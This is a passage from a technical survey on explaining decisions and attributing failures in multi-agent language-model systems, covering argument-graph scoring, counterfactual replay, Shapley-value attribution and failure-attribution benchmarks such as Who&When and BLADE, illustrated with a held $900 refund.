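The formula can overrule the Orchestrator's initial scores. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the arguments raise one answer's score from 0.55 to 0.71 and lower a rival's from 0.72 to 0.69, so the first answer finishes ahead by only 0.02.

They tested how often such reversals improve the answer on seven question sets with known answers, using three experts that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table compares ARGORA's answer with the one that started with the highest base score. It also gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three answers from the same model with a similar prompt.

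| Questions | Experts disagreed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | ARGORA accuracy | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 180 of 500 | 20 | 11 | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86 of 500 | 14 | 5 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 61 of 500 | 8 | 4 | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 106 of 198 | 12 | 10 | 45.0% | 45.9% |
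| MuSR, murder mysteries | 57 of 250 | 14 | 7 | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| MuSR, object placement | 75 of 256 | 7 | 11 | 52.3% | 51.1% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 70 of 250 | 9 | 8 | 56.4% | 53.2% |

Across all seven sets, the arguments corrected 84 wrong answers and made 56 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 28 answers in 2,454 questions, or about one percentage point. The difference between corrected and spoiled answers was statistically significant at the 5% level only on MedQA.

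The majority vote is also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the variation between repeated answers, so the extra votes added little. ARGORA made many more model calls per question than the three in the vote, and took 89 to 129 seconds on average. With GPT-5-mini and five experts, it corrected 17 team-allocation answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, but on GPQA Diamond it corrected 9 and made 14 wrong.

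The choice of formula also affects the decision. Applying a different published formula to the same GPQA Diamond graphs raised accuracy from 45.0% to 48.0%. Jin and colleagues picked that formula after seeing which answers were correct, so the gain is not a fair estimate of performance, but it does show that the same arguments and scores can produce different winners. An override record should therefore include the formula's name and its value of κ.

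### When a judge overrules the formula

ARGORA has a further step that can replace the calculated answer. Acting as a judge, the Orchestrator rates the answers using the main arguments and a shortened transcript, but not the scores or the graph. If it rates a different answer highest, the software divides that rating by the sum of the judge's ratings, and divides the calculated answer's strength by the sum of all the strengths. An override is possible only if the first fraction is at least as large as the second.

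The software then looks for a single arrow whose deletion would make the judge's preferred answer win. Of these, it picks the one whose deletion brings the strengths closest to the judge's ratings, with a small penalty for changing the graph. If that deletion scores better than leaving the graph unchanged, the judge's answer becomes the final one.

This step rarely changed the result. The judge and the formula chose different answers on 136 of the 2,454 GPT-4o-mini questions, but the overrides corrected only three wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. Without the comparison of shares, they would have corrected 11 answers and made 19 wrong.

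In these cases the graph no longer explains the decision as it did before. The software deleted that arrow because removing it produces the answer the judge had already chosen. If ARGORA deletes the argument about the address and pays the refund, the deletion shows how to make the graph agree with the judge, but the judge may have preferred payment for an unrelated reason.

### Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans

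Older kinds of agent can explain their actions by referring to their own program. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the program explicitly stores what the agent takes to be true, the goals it may pursue and the goals it has committed to. A programmer writes plans that specify what the agent should do in given circumstances. For example, a refund agent might have a plan to freeze any payment when the delivery address has recently changed.

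In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) turn the agents' logs into explanations. They use JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent systems, and Jason, a language for programming the agents. JaCaMo logs events automatically, and the software turns them into a written narrative of what happened. When a user asks about one event, the explanation includes only the earlier events causally linked to it.

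The same log can be used to write narratives for different readers. All the sentences below except the last, which is invented, adapt templates from *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (2023), an earlier version of the work.

| Level | Reader | Sentence about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmer | Plan [freeze_payment] selected, state: executing |
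| Design | Software designer | I executed action [freeze] because of intention [hold refund] |
| Domain | Customer or manager | The refund is on hold because the delivery address changed |

Rules build each higher level by matching patterns of events at the level below. Yan and colleagues built a prototype for the first two levels and left the domain level for later because it needs knowledge of the particular business. They let whoever defines the events at each level also define what counts as a causal link, and note that the quality of the explanations depends on that definition.

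For a single agent, this approach can record one kind of override directly. If a new event makes the refund agent suspend its goal of paying, the log contains the suspended goal and the reason. A dispute between the refund agent, the fraud agent and the supervisor is harder to trace, because the 2023 version covers only the behaviour of individual agents, so someone would still have to connect the three logs.

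The explanation of the freeze is reliable because it shows the plan that the program ran, but it is limited to what the programmer wrote. The log can show that a changed address triggered the freeze, but not why the programmer thought that was a good reason to freeze a payment.

### Where the guarantee ends

Cynthia Rudin made the general case for such systems in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). People often explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong for some inputs, since a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. People who rely on the explanation cannot easily tell which cases it gets wrong. For important decisions, she therefore recommends a model whose own calculation people can follow.

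Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts have used.

ARGORA's last step meets Rudin's standard when no judge intervenes, because the formula that explains the choice also produced it. But while Rudin's rules use facts that a court can check, such as a defendant's age, ARGORA's formula uses arguments, agreements and scores that language models produced, and it doesn't show how they produced them.

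In the refund case, changing one of these inputs is enough to change the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, "pay" stays at or above 0.5 as long as the attacker scores no more than 0.6. An attacker score of 0.5 would leave the claim at 0.55 and the customer would get the money, whereas the actual score of 0.8 leaves it at 0.4. The decision therefore depends on why the Orchestrator chose 0.8, and the graph contains only the number. The Orchestrator writes a short assessment before each rating, but that text raises the same doubt as the supervisor's stated reason.

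The score also doesn't guarantee that the argument is true. The Orchestrator's three criteria cover relevance, support and logic, so a well-argued claim about an address that never changed could still score highly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot ensure factual accuracy when all the experts share a false belief.

Their own experiment gives some idea of how much the scores contribute. They kept the graphs and the formula but set every base score to 0.5. Accuracy fell on all seven sets of questions, by between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points. The scores therefore helped on average, but this does not show whether any particular score was justified.

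The formula still makes a decision easier to dispute. A reviewer who thinks the address change should score 0.5 can enter that number and see that the refund would go out, without guessing how a supervisor model would have reacted. The disagreement is then about a single score, and settling it takes evidence about the address and tests of the model that produced the original score.

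## Measuring each agent's influence by changing its output

The supervisor in the refund case is a language model, not a formula like ARGORA's, so measuring the effect of the fraud agent's message requires counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the supervisor with that message changed. Repeating this for every agent produces an influence graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first affected the second. Many other agent graphs look the same but are based on weaker evidence.

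### Three graphs of the same run

An exposure graph has an arrow from the fraud agent to the supervisor if the supervisor could read the fraud agent's message. A log of each agent's inputs is enough to draw it. In a reuse graph, the arrow means that content from the fraud agent's message reappears in the supervisor's, which software can check by comparing the texts. In a causal graph, the arrow means that changing the fraud agent's message would change the supervisor's decision, which takes an experiment to establish.

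Suppose the fraud agent mentions the new delivery address and the supervisor repeats this as its reason for holding the refund. The exposure graph and the reuse graph both contain an arrow from the fraud agent to the supervisor. But the supervisor also read the case file, which lists the address change, and might have held the refund without the fraud agent's message. The reuse graph also omits the fraud agent's influence if the word "fraud" leads the supervisor to hold the refund but the supervisor gives a different reason.

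Direct influence requires exposure. In the mathematical model in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the arrows of actual influence are always a subset of the arrows of exposure, because agents have limited attention and do not use everything they receive.

The exposure graph alone cannot predict a group's decision if the wording of messages affects how much weight agents give them. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) sketches a proof that two systems with the same connections and starting opinions can then settle on different outcomes. An experiment in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) supports this. It kept the agents and their connections fixed and reversed only the stance of the opening post. In one setting with GPT-4.1, the average change in belief between the first and tenth rounds went from +0.093 to −0.141. The direction of change reversed in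 three of the four combinations of model and set-up. In the fourth, the model's prior opinion was so strong that the post affected only the size of the change.

### How CAIR ranks agents

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for ranking the agents in a workflow by their influence on its final output. The user supplies a set of representative requests, ideally one for each kind of task the workflow can perform. For each request, CAIR does the following:

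1. It runs the workflow normally and records every agent's input and output.
2. It has a language model replace one agent's output with a very different one that would still be a valid response to the same input.
3. It runs the rest of the workflow from that point.
4. It compares the new run with the original, then repeats the process for the next output.

The comparison has two parts. To measure how much a text has changed, CAIR converts both versions into vectors that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between them. Let F be this distance for the workflow's final output and A the distance for the altered agent's own output. Let r be the share of agent calls still unfinished at the moment of the change, counting the altered one. The change in output is then:

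C = F − r × A

The subtraction is meant to stop a larger alteration from counting as greater influence. The second part, W, is the number of edits needed to turn the original sequence of agents into the new one, so it captures cases where the altered message causes different agents to run. The influence score is a weighted sum, 0.6C + 0.4W in the experiments. An agent that runs several times keeps its highest score.

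In the refund workflow, the refund agent runs first, the fraud agent second and the supervisor third, so r is 2/3 for the fraud agent and 1/3 for the supervisor. Suppose that altering either agent changes its own output by 0.6 and the final output by 0.5, and leaves the sequence unchanged. C is then 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the fraud agent and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the supervisor. The supervisor's score is three times as high, although the two alterations and their effects were equally large. Giloni and colleagues report that agents late in a fixed chain rank higher under every method they tried. CAIR's formula itself contributes to that pattern. *ValueFlow* (2026), which measures how a change in one agent's values spreads to others, reports an agent's responsiveness separately from the effect of the network's structure.

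The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of whether the decision changed. "Pay the $900 refund" and "hold the $900 refund" differ by one word and may have similar vectors, while two outputs that both hold the refund but give different explanations may be further apart. Someone investigating an override here would do better to check whether the payment goes out.

CAIR instructs the model that writes the replacements to make each message as different as possible from the original while preserving its "main elements". This also leaves it unclear whether a replacement should change the agent's decision or only its reason. If the fraud agent wrote "hold, the address changed", the replacement could be "pay, the address is confirmed", which would test whether the agent's decision mattered, or "hold, the card is new", which would test whether its reason mattered. For agents that choose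 which other agents run, the instructions require a different choice.

### What the rankings agree with

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 workflows covering 230 tasks, all generated by a chain of language-model calls. Ten workflows ran their agents in a fixed sequence. In another ten, an orchestrator chose the next agent after every step. In the last ten, a router picked one of three agent sequences at the start and had no further role.

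No one knew the true ranking of the agents in these workflows, so the researchers built a reference ranking. For each task, they ran the workflow on 150 requests and represented each agent's contribution by the difference between its input and output. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the final output from these contributions, then ranked the agents using SHAP, a standard tool for estimating how much each input matters to a model's prediction.

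The table shows how often CAIR matched this reference. It also gives the result for eigenvector centrality, a measure from network theory that scores an agent by how well connected its neighbours are.

| Workflow | Same top agent: CAIR | Same top agent: centrality | Same full ranking: CAIR | Same full ranking: centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 35% | 48% | 24% | 26% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% | 24% | 0% |
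| Router | 93% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 76% | 49% | 29% | 9% |

CAIR's advantage comes from workflows in which the sequence of agents varies. In fixed chains, a measure that ignores the agents' output did slightly better than CAIR. The perfect scores for orchestrator workflows mean little, because the orchestrator is nearly always the most influential agent.

Agreement with the reference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference comes from ordinary runs in which nobody changed anything. It reflects which contributions vary with the final output, so two agents that react to the same feature of a request could both appear important even if only one affects the result. Where CAIR and the reference disagreed, two researchers from the team who had not developed CAIR judged which ranking looked more sensible. They preferred CAIR's in 58% of cases overall and 48% for routers.

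When a new request arrives during live use, CAIR finds the most similar representative request and reuses its ranking without rerunning anything, which takes almost no time. Across nine workflows, applying toxicity filters only to the top-ranked half of the agents cut running time by 28% compared with filtering every call, but lowered the rate of non-toxic outputs by about 5%.

A borrowed ranking is enough for deciding where to place filters, but it cannot explain why a particular refund was held. It might indicate that the fraud agent usually matters for refunds of expensive cameras. But CAIR never altered the messages in this customer's case, so the ranking cannot show whether the fraud agent mattered to the hold on the $900 refund.

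The advance work is slow. Fully analyzing a run with J agent calls takes about J(J + 1)/2 calls, because each time an output is changed, everything after it must be run again. The longest analysis in the experiments, of a run with 13 agent calls, took 24 minutes. Giloni and colleagues estimate that analyzing 15 representative requests with 70 calls each would take almost a week.

### How EDGE tests links between errors

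CAIR gives each agent one score for its effect on the final result, so it doesn't show which intermediate message led to which later one. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tests individual links, but these connect types of error, such as "formatting error", instead of agents.

Hou and colleagues start from two collections of failed or flawed runs whose errors are already labeled. TRAIL has 148 traces and 19 types of error, and MAST has 393 traces and 13 types. EDGE adds a candidate link from error A to error B if three conditions hold. A must come first in at least 55% of the traces where the order is clear, B must be at least five percentage points more common in traces with A than in those without it, and at least three traces must contain both. A statistical pruning step then removes links that the others make unnecessary, leaving 13 candidates for TRAIL and 23 for MAST.

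These candidate links are still correlations, since a hard task could cause both errors. To test a link, EDGE picks traces in which error A precedes error B and has GPT-4o rewrite the step where A first appears. A second call to GPT-4o checks that the repair removed A. The run then continues from the repaired step, and a third call checks whether B still occurs. EDGE keeps the link if B's frequency falls by more than 15 percentage points.

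Twelve of the 13 TRAIL links survived, but only 11 of the 23 MAST links did. In one surviving link, repairing formatting errors in an early step reduced later failures in handling context. The two survival rates are not directly comparable because Hou and colleagues could rerun the TRAIL agents, while MAST contains only recorded conversations, so GPT-4o had to write an imagined continuation. In about 70% of the MAST cases, the judge could not determine what had happened to B.

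The 15-point threshold is easier to pass than it seems. EDGE tests a link only on traces that contain B, so B's original frequency is always 100%, and the measured effect is the share of reruns without B. If B is an error that comes and goes by chance, it could disappear from a fifth of the reruns without any repair, and the link would still pass. A link could also pass based on a single repaired run.

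#### What fixed tool outputs leave out

During the rerun, EDGE keeps every tool output as it was in the original trace. The rerun therefore cannot send a second payment or read a database entry that someone has since changed, and any difference must come from the repair or from the model's own variation.

Reusing recorded tool outputs also blocks one of the main ways errors spread. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order number, receives the record of a $90 cable, and wrongly tells the customer that the claim exceeds the purchase price. EDGE repairs the order number, but the fixed database reply still describes the cable. The agent therefore makes the same wrong statement, and the test shows no link between the two errors, although a live lookup would have returned the camera's record and prevented the second one. The repaired agent might also call a tool that the original run never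 used, so there would be no recorded output to return.

EDGE therefore measures how an error spreads through the agents' reasoning but not its effects through tools, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. A missing arrow may mean only that the influence passed through a tool.

### When several agents cause the same result

Changing one output at a time misses an agent's influence when the other agents would produce the same result without it, as with the two equally strong attackers in the ARGORA example. Suppose the retailer replaces its supervisor with three reviewer models and blocks a refund if at least two reject it. All three reject the $900 refund. If any one of them had approved it, the other two would still have blocked it, so each reviewer's measured effect is zero, even though the reviewers alone stopped the payment.

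*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in multi-agent systems, therefore compares the effect of removing all the agents at once with the effects of removing each one separately. For the three reviewers, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects add up to 0. This gap shows that the reviewers caused the outcome jointly, but not how much each one contributed.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does assign shares. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes it as the average value that an agent adds when it joins a team, over all the teams it could join. Let N be the set of n agents, and let v(S) be the result when only the agents in S take part. Here v(S) is 1 if the refund is blocked and 0 if it goes out. Agent i's Shapley value is:

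φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not include i. Adding the agents one at a time in every possible order, and averaging the change each agent makes, gives the same value. Three reviewers have six possible orders. In each order, the first rejection blocks nothing, the second blocks the refund, and the third adds nothing. Each reviewer comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6, or one third. The values always add up to the joint effect, which is 1 here.

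Researchers have long used the same idea to study voting. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites 1954 work by Shapley and Martin Shubik, who measured a committee member's power by how often that member's vote was decisive.

The equal split assumes that the reviewers vote independently. Suppose the second and third reviewers copy the first and would approve the refund if they had not seen its rejection. If the engineer reruns them for every combination, a block requires the first reviewer and at least one other. The first reviewer's arrival is decisive in four of the six orders, and each of the others is decisive in one, so the shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, so an engineer who reuses them would get one third each and miss the copying.

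Joint causes can also lead to the opposite mistake, assigning too much responsibility. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so a one-at-a-time test gives each step full responsibility and counts the failure twice. In an artificial process with a known answer, Shah's estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

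The drawback is that an exact Shapley value requires the result for every possible set of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ sets. That is 8 sets for three reviewers, 8,192 for 13 agents and more than a million for 20, and each set may need several reruns. Shah instead samples random orders of arrival and reports a confidence interval for each value. This keeps the number of runs within a chosen limit, but a low limit gives wide intervals that may not distinguish one agent's influence from another's.

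### Telling influence from chance

Even at a temperature of zero, a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input because, as Shah notes, the number of requests processed together affects how numbers are rounded. So if the supervisor changes its verdict after an engineer alters the fraud agent's message, it might have done so without the alteration.

The remedy is to rerun the original message too. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this when testing whether replacing a single action can rescue a failed run. It restores the state just before the action, then lets the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. It subtracts the success rate of the original-action runs, which serve as a placebo, from that of the replacement runs.

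Suppose the supervisor pays the refund in three of five reruns without the fraud agent's message, and in one of five with the message unchanged. The effect of removing the message is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points, though five runs on each side give only a rough estimate. Neither CAIR's score nor EDGE's threshold subtracts such a baseline, so both can count ordinary variation between runs as influence.

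The placebo also helps with a problem that Shah identifies: changing an early step gives every later step another chance to turn out differently. An irrelevant greeting from the refund agent could appear to affect the outcome only because the supervisor had to decide again. With a placebo, the supervisor decides again in both sets of reruns, so this effect cancels out on average. For a single agent's run, Shah instead locates the cause at the latest step where resampling still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

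Rerunning a replay cannot correct an error in its starting state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging reduces random noise but generally does not remove a systematic shift. To check the starting state, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action that preceded the change and confirm that the environment returns exactly the same observations. Restoring the model's internal state is harder. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a model returns to that state when it receives the recorded text again. It calls for a control that measures how much variation the replay procedure itself adds.

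### Choosing a realistic replacement

The result of every replay also depends on what replaces the original message. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), which locates important events by removing them, notes that correcting or swapping events would identify different ones as important.

Deleting an agent's output is the simplest change, but it can create a situation the other agents never face in practice. If the supervisor always receives a fraud report, an empty field might make it hold the refund because something seems broken. The fraud agent would then appear to have no influence, since the refund stays on hold with or without its report. HANSARD reduces this risk by ensuring that later agents find no message rather than an error, though a missing report can still look suspicious.

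CAIR's replacements are meant to avoid the problem by staying within the agent's role and style. They are still extreme, because they are designed to differ as much as possible from the original output, and a supervisor might react strongly to a message that the fraud agent would never write. EDGE limits its repairs with a separate template for each type of error, and the templates forbid the repairing model from inventing facts or tool results so that it cannot supply the answer itself. Canale and Soulis go further and discard any free text in the replacement action, which prevents the model that proposes the action from passing instructions to the agent.

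Shah draws a new message from the same model with the same input instead of inventing one. The new message is realistic because the model itself produced it, but this method measures only the effect of variation between draws. If the fraud agent would write "hold" in 99 of 100 draws, new draws will almost never change the outcome, and the agent will seem unimportant, even though replacing its message with a plausible "pay" might release the $900 every time.

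## Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Counterfactual replay requires a system that can be run again. Often an engineer has only the log of a failed run and wants to know which agent to repair. Identifying the agent and step responsible for the failure is called failure attribution. If the run produced a correct result that a later step displaced, the responsible step is the one that displaced it.

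### How people labelled the failures in Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the logs, each with at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

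Each log carries a label for the agent and step that made the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent i at step t and replace it with a correct action. Everything before step t stays as it was, and the later actions change to fit the correction. With τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ for the corrected run, the mistake is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1  and  Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the label goes to the earliest.

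Three experts labelled the logs by reading them, without carrying out these corrections. They divided the logs among themselves and spent 84 hours on them in total. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The experts disagreed on some of the uncertain cases when they first voted, then discussed them until everyone agreed. Each expert also checked another's work afterward. Because only one expert initially labelled each log, the dataset provides no measure of how often two people would independently have chosen the same step.

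The experts' written guidelines also differ from the formula. If several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, even if it was not the earliest decisive one. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. The guidelines explicitly allowed for some subjectivity.

### Three ways of asking a model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels, using three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it picks which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

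The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over both kinds of log and over trials with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods, and the step score is less than three percentage points above chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparing agents requires the whole log, but models have trouble finding one detail in a long text. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero.

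The methods were unreliable on any single log but more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve first.

### A correct result lost in a handoff

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a failed run in which the agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. One step ran code that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent to use this output misread it and reported Honolulu and Quincy, and that pair went into the final answer.

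The code produced a correct proposal, but the misreading took effect instead. This was an override without a dispute, because no component flagged the code's result as wrong. The error is easy to overlook, since Quincy and Braintree are neighbouring towns in Massachusetts.

A reviewer who starts from the end of the log first finds the mistake in the final answer, which faithfully copies what the previous agent reported. Repairing the agent that wrote the final answer would leave the cause in place, and in another run the same misreading could spread through a different agent. To find the origin, the reviewer has to work backwards, comparing each statement with its source until the two disagree.

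Correcting only the final answer would also have made this run succeed, so the formula doesn't exclude the copy if a reviewer counts copying a wrong result as a mistake. The misreading gets the label because the rule is to choose the earliest mistake.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

A later dataset, TraceElephant, uses a different rule. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Under this rule, an error does not yet make failure inevitable if a later component is explicitly responsible for catching it. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, and a verifier two steps later should detect it but doesn't, so the paper assigns the failure to the verifier.

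Suppose the presidents run had included a verifier with instructions to compare the reported towns with the code's output. The two rules would then name different steps:

| Step | Event | Responsible step under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code returns Braintree and Honolulu | |
| 2 | An agent reports Honolulu and Quincy | Who&When |
| 3 | The verifier approves the report | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* |
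| 4 | The system submits Honolulu and Quincy | |

Under the Who&When rule, the failure traces to step 2, because correcting that step saves the run and no earlier step is wrong. Under the other rule, it traces to step 3, where the system lost its last planned chance to recover. Both answers fit the facts. An engineer who wants fewer misreadings should work on the agent at step 2, while one who wants misreadings to do less damage should work on the verifier.

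Both definitions have problems if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues adjust the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, then fixing almost any early mistake produces a successful run, even if the agents had already repaired that mistake themselves. The formula would often select the first mistake in the log, whether or not it caused the failure.

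The formula in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* has the opposite problem. Language models vary from run to run, so the last agent in the presidents run might have looked at the code's output again and given the right answer. Failure was then not strictly inevitable until the system submitted its answer, so the formula would nearly always select a step near the end. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a chance of recovery only if some component was responsible for using it. The label then depends on the agents' assigned roles, so an engineer has to know those roles before applying the rule.

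Chen and colleagues' three annotators still sometimes disagreed when applying this rule. Before discussion, their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model that misses the labelled step may therefore have chosen one that an expert would have defended.

### What fuller records added

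Who&When contains what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. If an agent ignores a requirement, the log may not show whether the agent ever received it. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 logs in Who&When and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step in at least 21% of them.

TraceElephant records the inputs as well. Chen and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the language models they call to copy every request and reply. They collected 380 runs and kept the 220 that failed. These come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a programming system with a single agent, so its planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. The dataset also includes metadata, such as the agents' instructions and the system's design.

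They then gave GPT-4o tools for opening individual steps of a log and varied how much of the record it could read:

| Record available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in step accuracy, which is a rise of 13 percentage points. Inputs and metadata together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible, because an input shows what information an agent had and the metadata shows what the agent was supposed to do with it. For the refund on hold, the corresponding fields are each agent's input and the version of its instructions it followed.

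Even with the full record, the model identified the wrong step in seven out of ten failures. In Magentic-One runs, it found 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a late error often leaves a failed command or contradictory evidence nearby.

Rerunning the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. In this version, the model proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the task up to each one, and changed the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake. It then checked the next three steps for signs of improvement. The reruns did not continue to the end of the task, because Chen and colleagues found that correcting a step often fails to rescue a long run. They therefore tested whether a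 correction improved the agents' behaviour over those three steps, which is not a criterion in either definition of the responsible step.

### How BLADE checks each handoff

The presidents run shows why knowing where information came from is not enough to find the step behind a failure. The misreading depends on the code's output, and the final answer depends on the misreading, so a dependency graph uses the same kind of arrow for both links. Guo and colleagues designed BLADE to distinguish the two links by checking how each step used its source.

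BLADE puts its questions to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. It works in three stages:

1. For every step, Jev selects the earlier step that it mainly depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, or answers that there is none. BLADE keeps each link with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. BLADE takes up to two of the most likely sources for each step and asks Jev how the step used them.
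3. Jev reads the whole log together with these links and findings, and chooses the decisive step.

The second stage has nine possible answers. Four indicate that the step may have introduced an error: it treated an unverified claim as fact, used information that doesn't fit the task, misread its source, or corrected one problem while creating another. Another two indicate that the step passed on an existing error or repaired one. The remaining three are faithful use, no actual use, and too little evidence to decide. In the presidents run, the right answers would be "misinterpretation" for the handoff from the code and "propagation" for the handoff to the final answer.

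In the last stage, Jev can override these findings from its own earlier check, because every step remains a candidate, including those with no finding against them. A misreading may not have caused the failure, since it might have been harmless or a later agent might have corrected it.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on all 184 Who&When logs and on 1,044 logs from Who&When Pro, a later dataset with artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each of these failures was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and the result was kept only if the run then failed. The responsible step is therefore known from an experiment rather than a reader's judgement. The table shows step accuracy when Jev reads only the log, when it also has the links between steps, and when it has the findings about handoffs as well.

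| Logs | Log only | With links | Full BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | 54.3% | not reported | 65.4% |

The links alone helped inconsistently, but the findings improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in each of the four sets where Guo and colleagues separated the effects of the two. Randomly reassigning the links and findings to other pairs of steps removed most or all of the gain. This suggests that Jev used the information about particular handoffs in the findings and did not merely benefit from a longer prompt.

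On the natural failures, however, the gains amount to only a few logs. BLADE found the right step in 18 of the 58 Magentic-One logs, compared with 14 without the extra evidence, and plain binary search with Jev also found 18. The check was also far less informative on these failures. A decision that BLADE flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the artificial Magentic-One failures, but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When, where unflagged decisions were decisive 5.2% of the time. Real runs seem to contain many questionable uses of information that don't decide the outcome.

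Checking more handoffs did not reliably help. On three of the sets, BLADE did as well as or better than a version that checked every pair of steps, although it checked only 13% to 23% as many pairs.

### The best scores in 2026

Much of the progress since 2025 came from better models. Jev found the decisive step in 50.0% of cases just by reading the whole CaptainAgent log, without being given the correct answer, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o. BLADE's handoff checks raised accuracy by another four percentage points.

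Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial models with ordinary prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages correspond to a test set of 63 CaptainAgent logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, so a single Magentic-One log changes the Magentic-One score by 3.6 percentage points. The table compares the best of these models with BLADE and with the best GPT-4o method of 2025 for each column. Neither BLADE nor the GPT-4o methods were given the correct answer.

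| System | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

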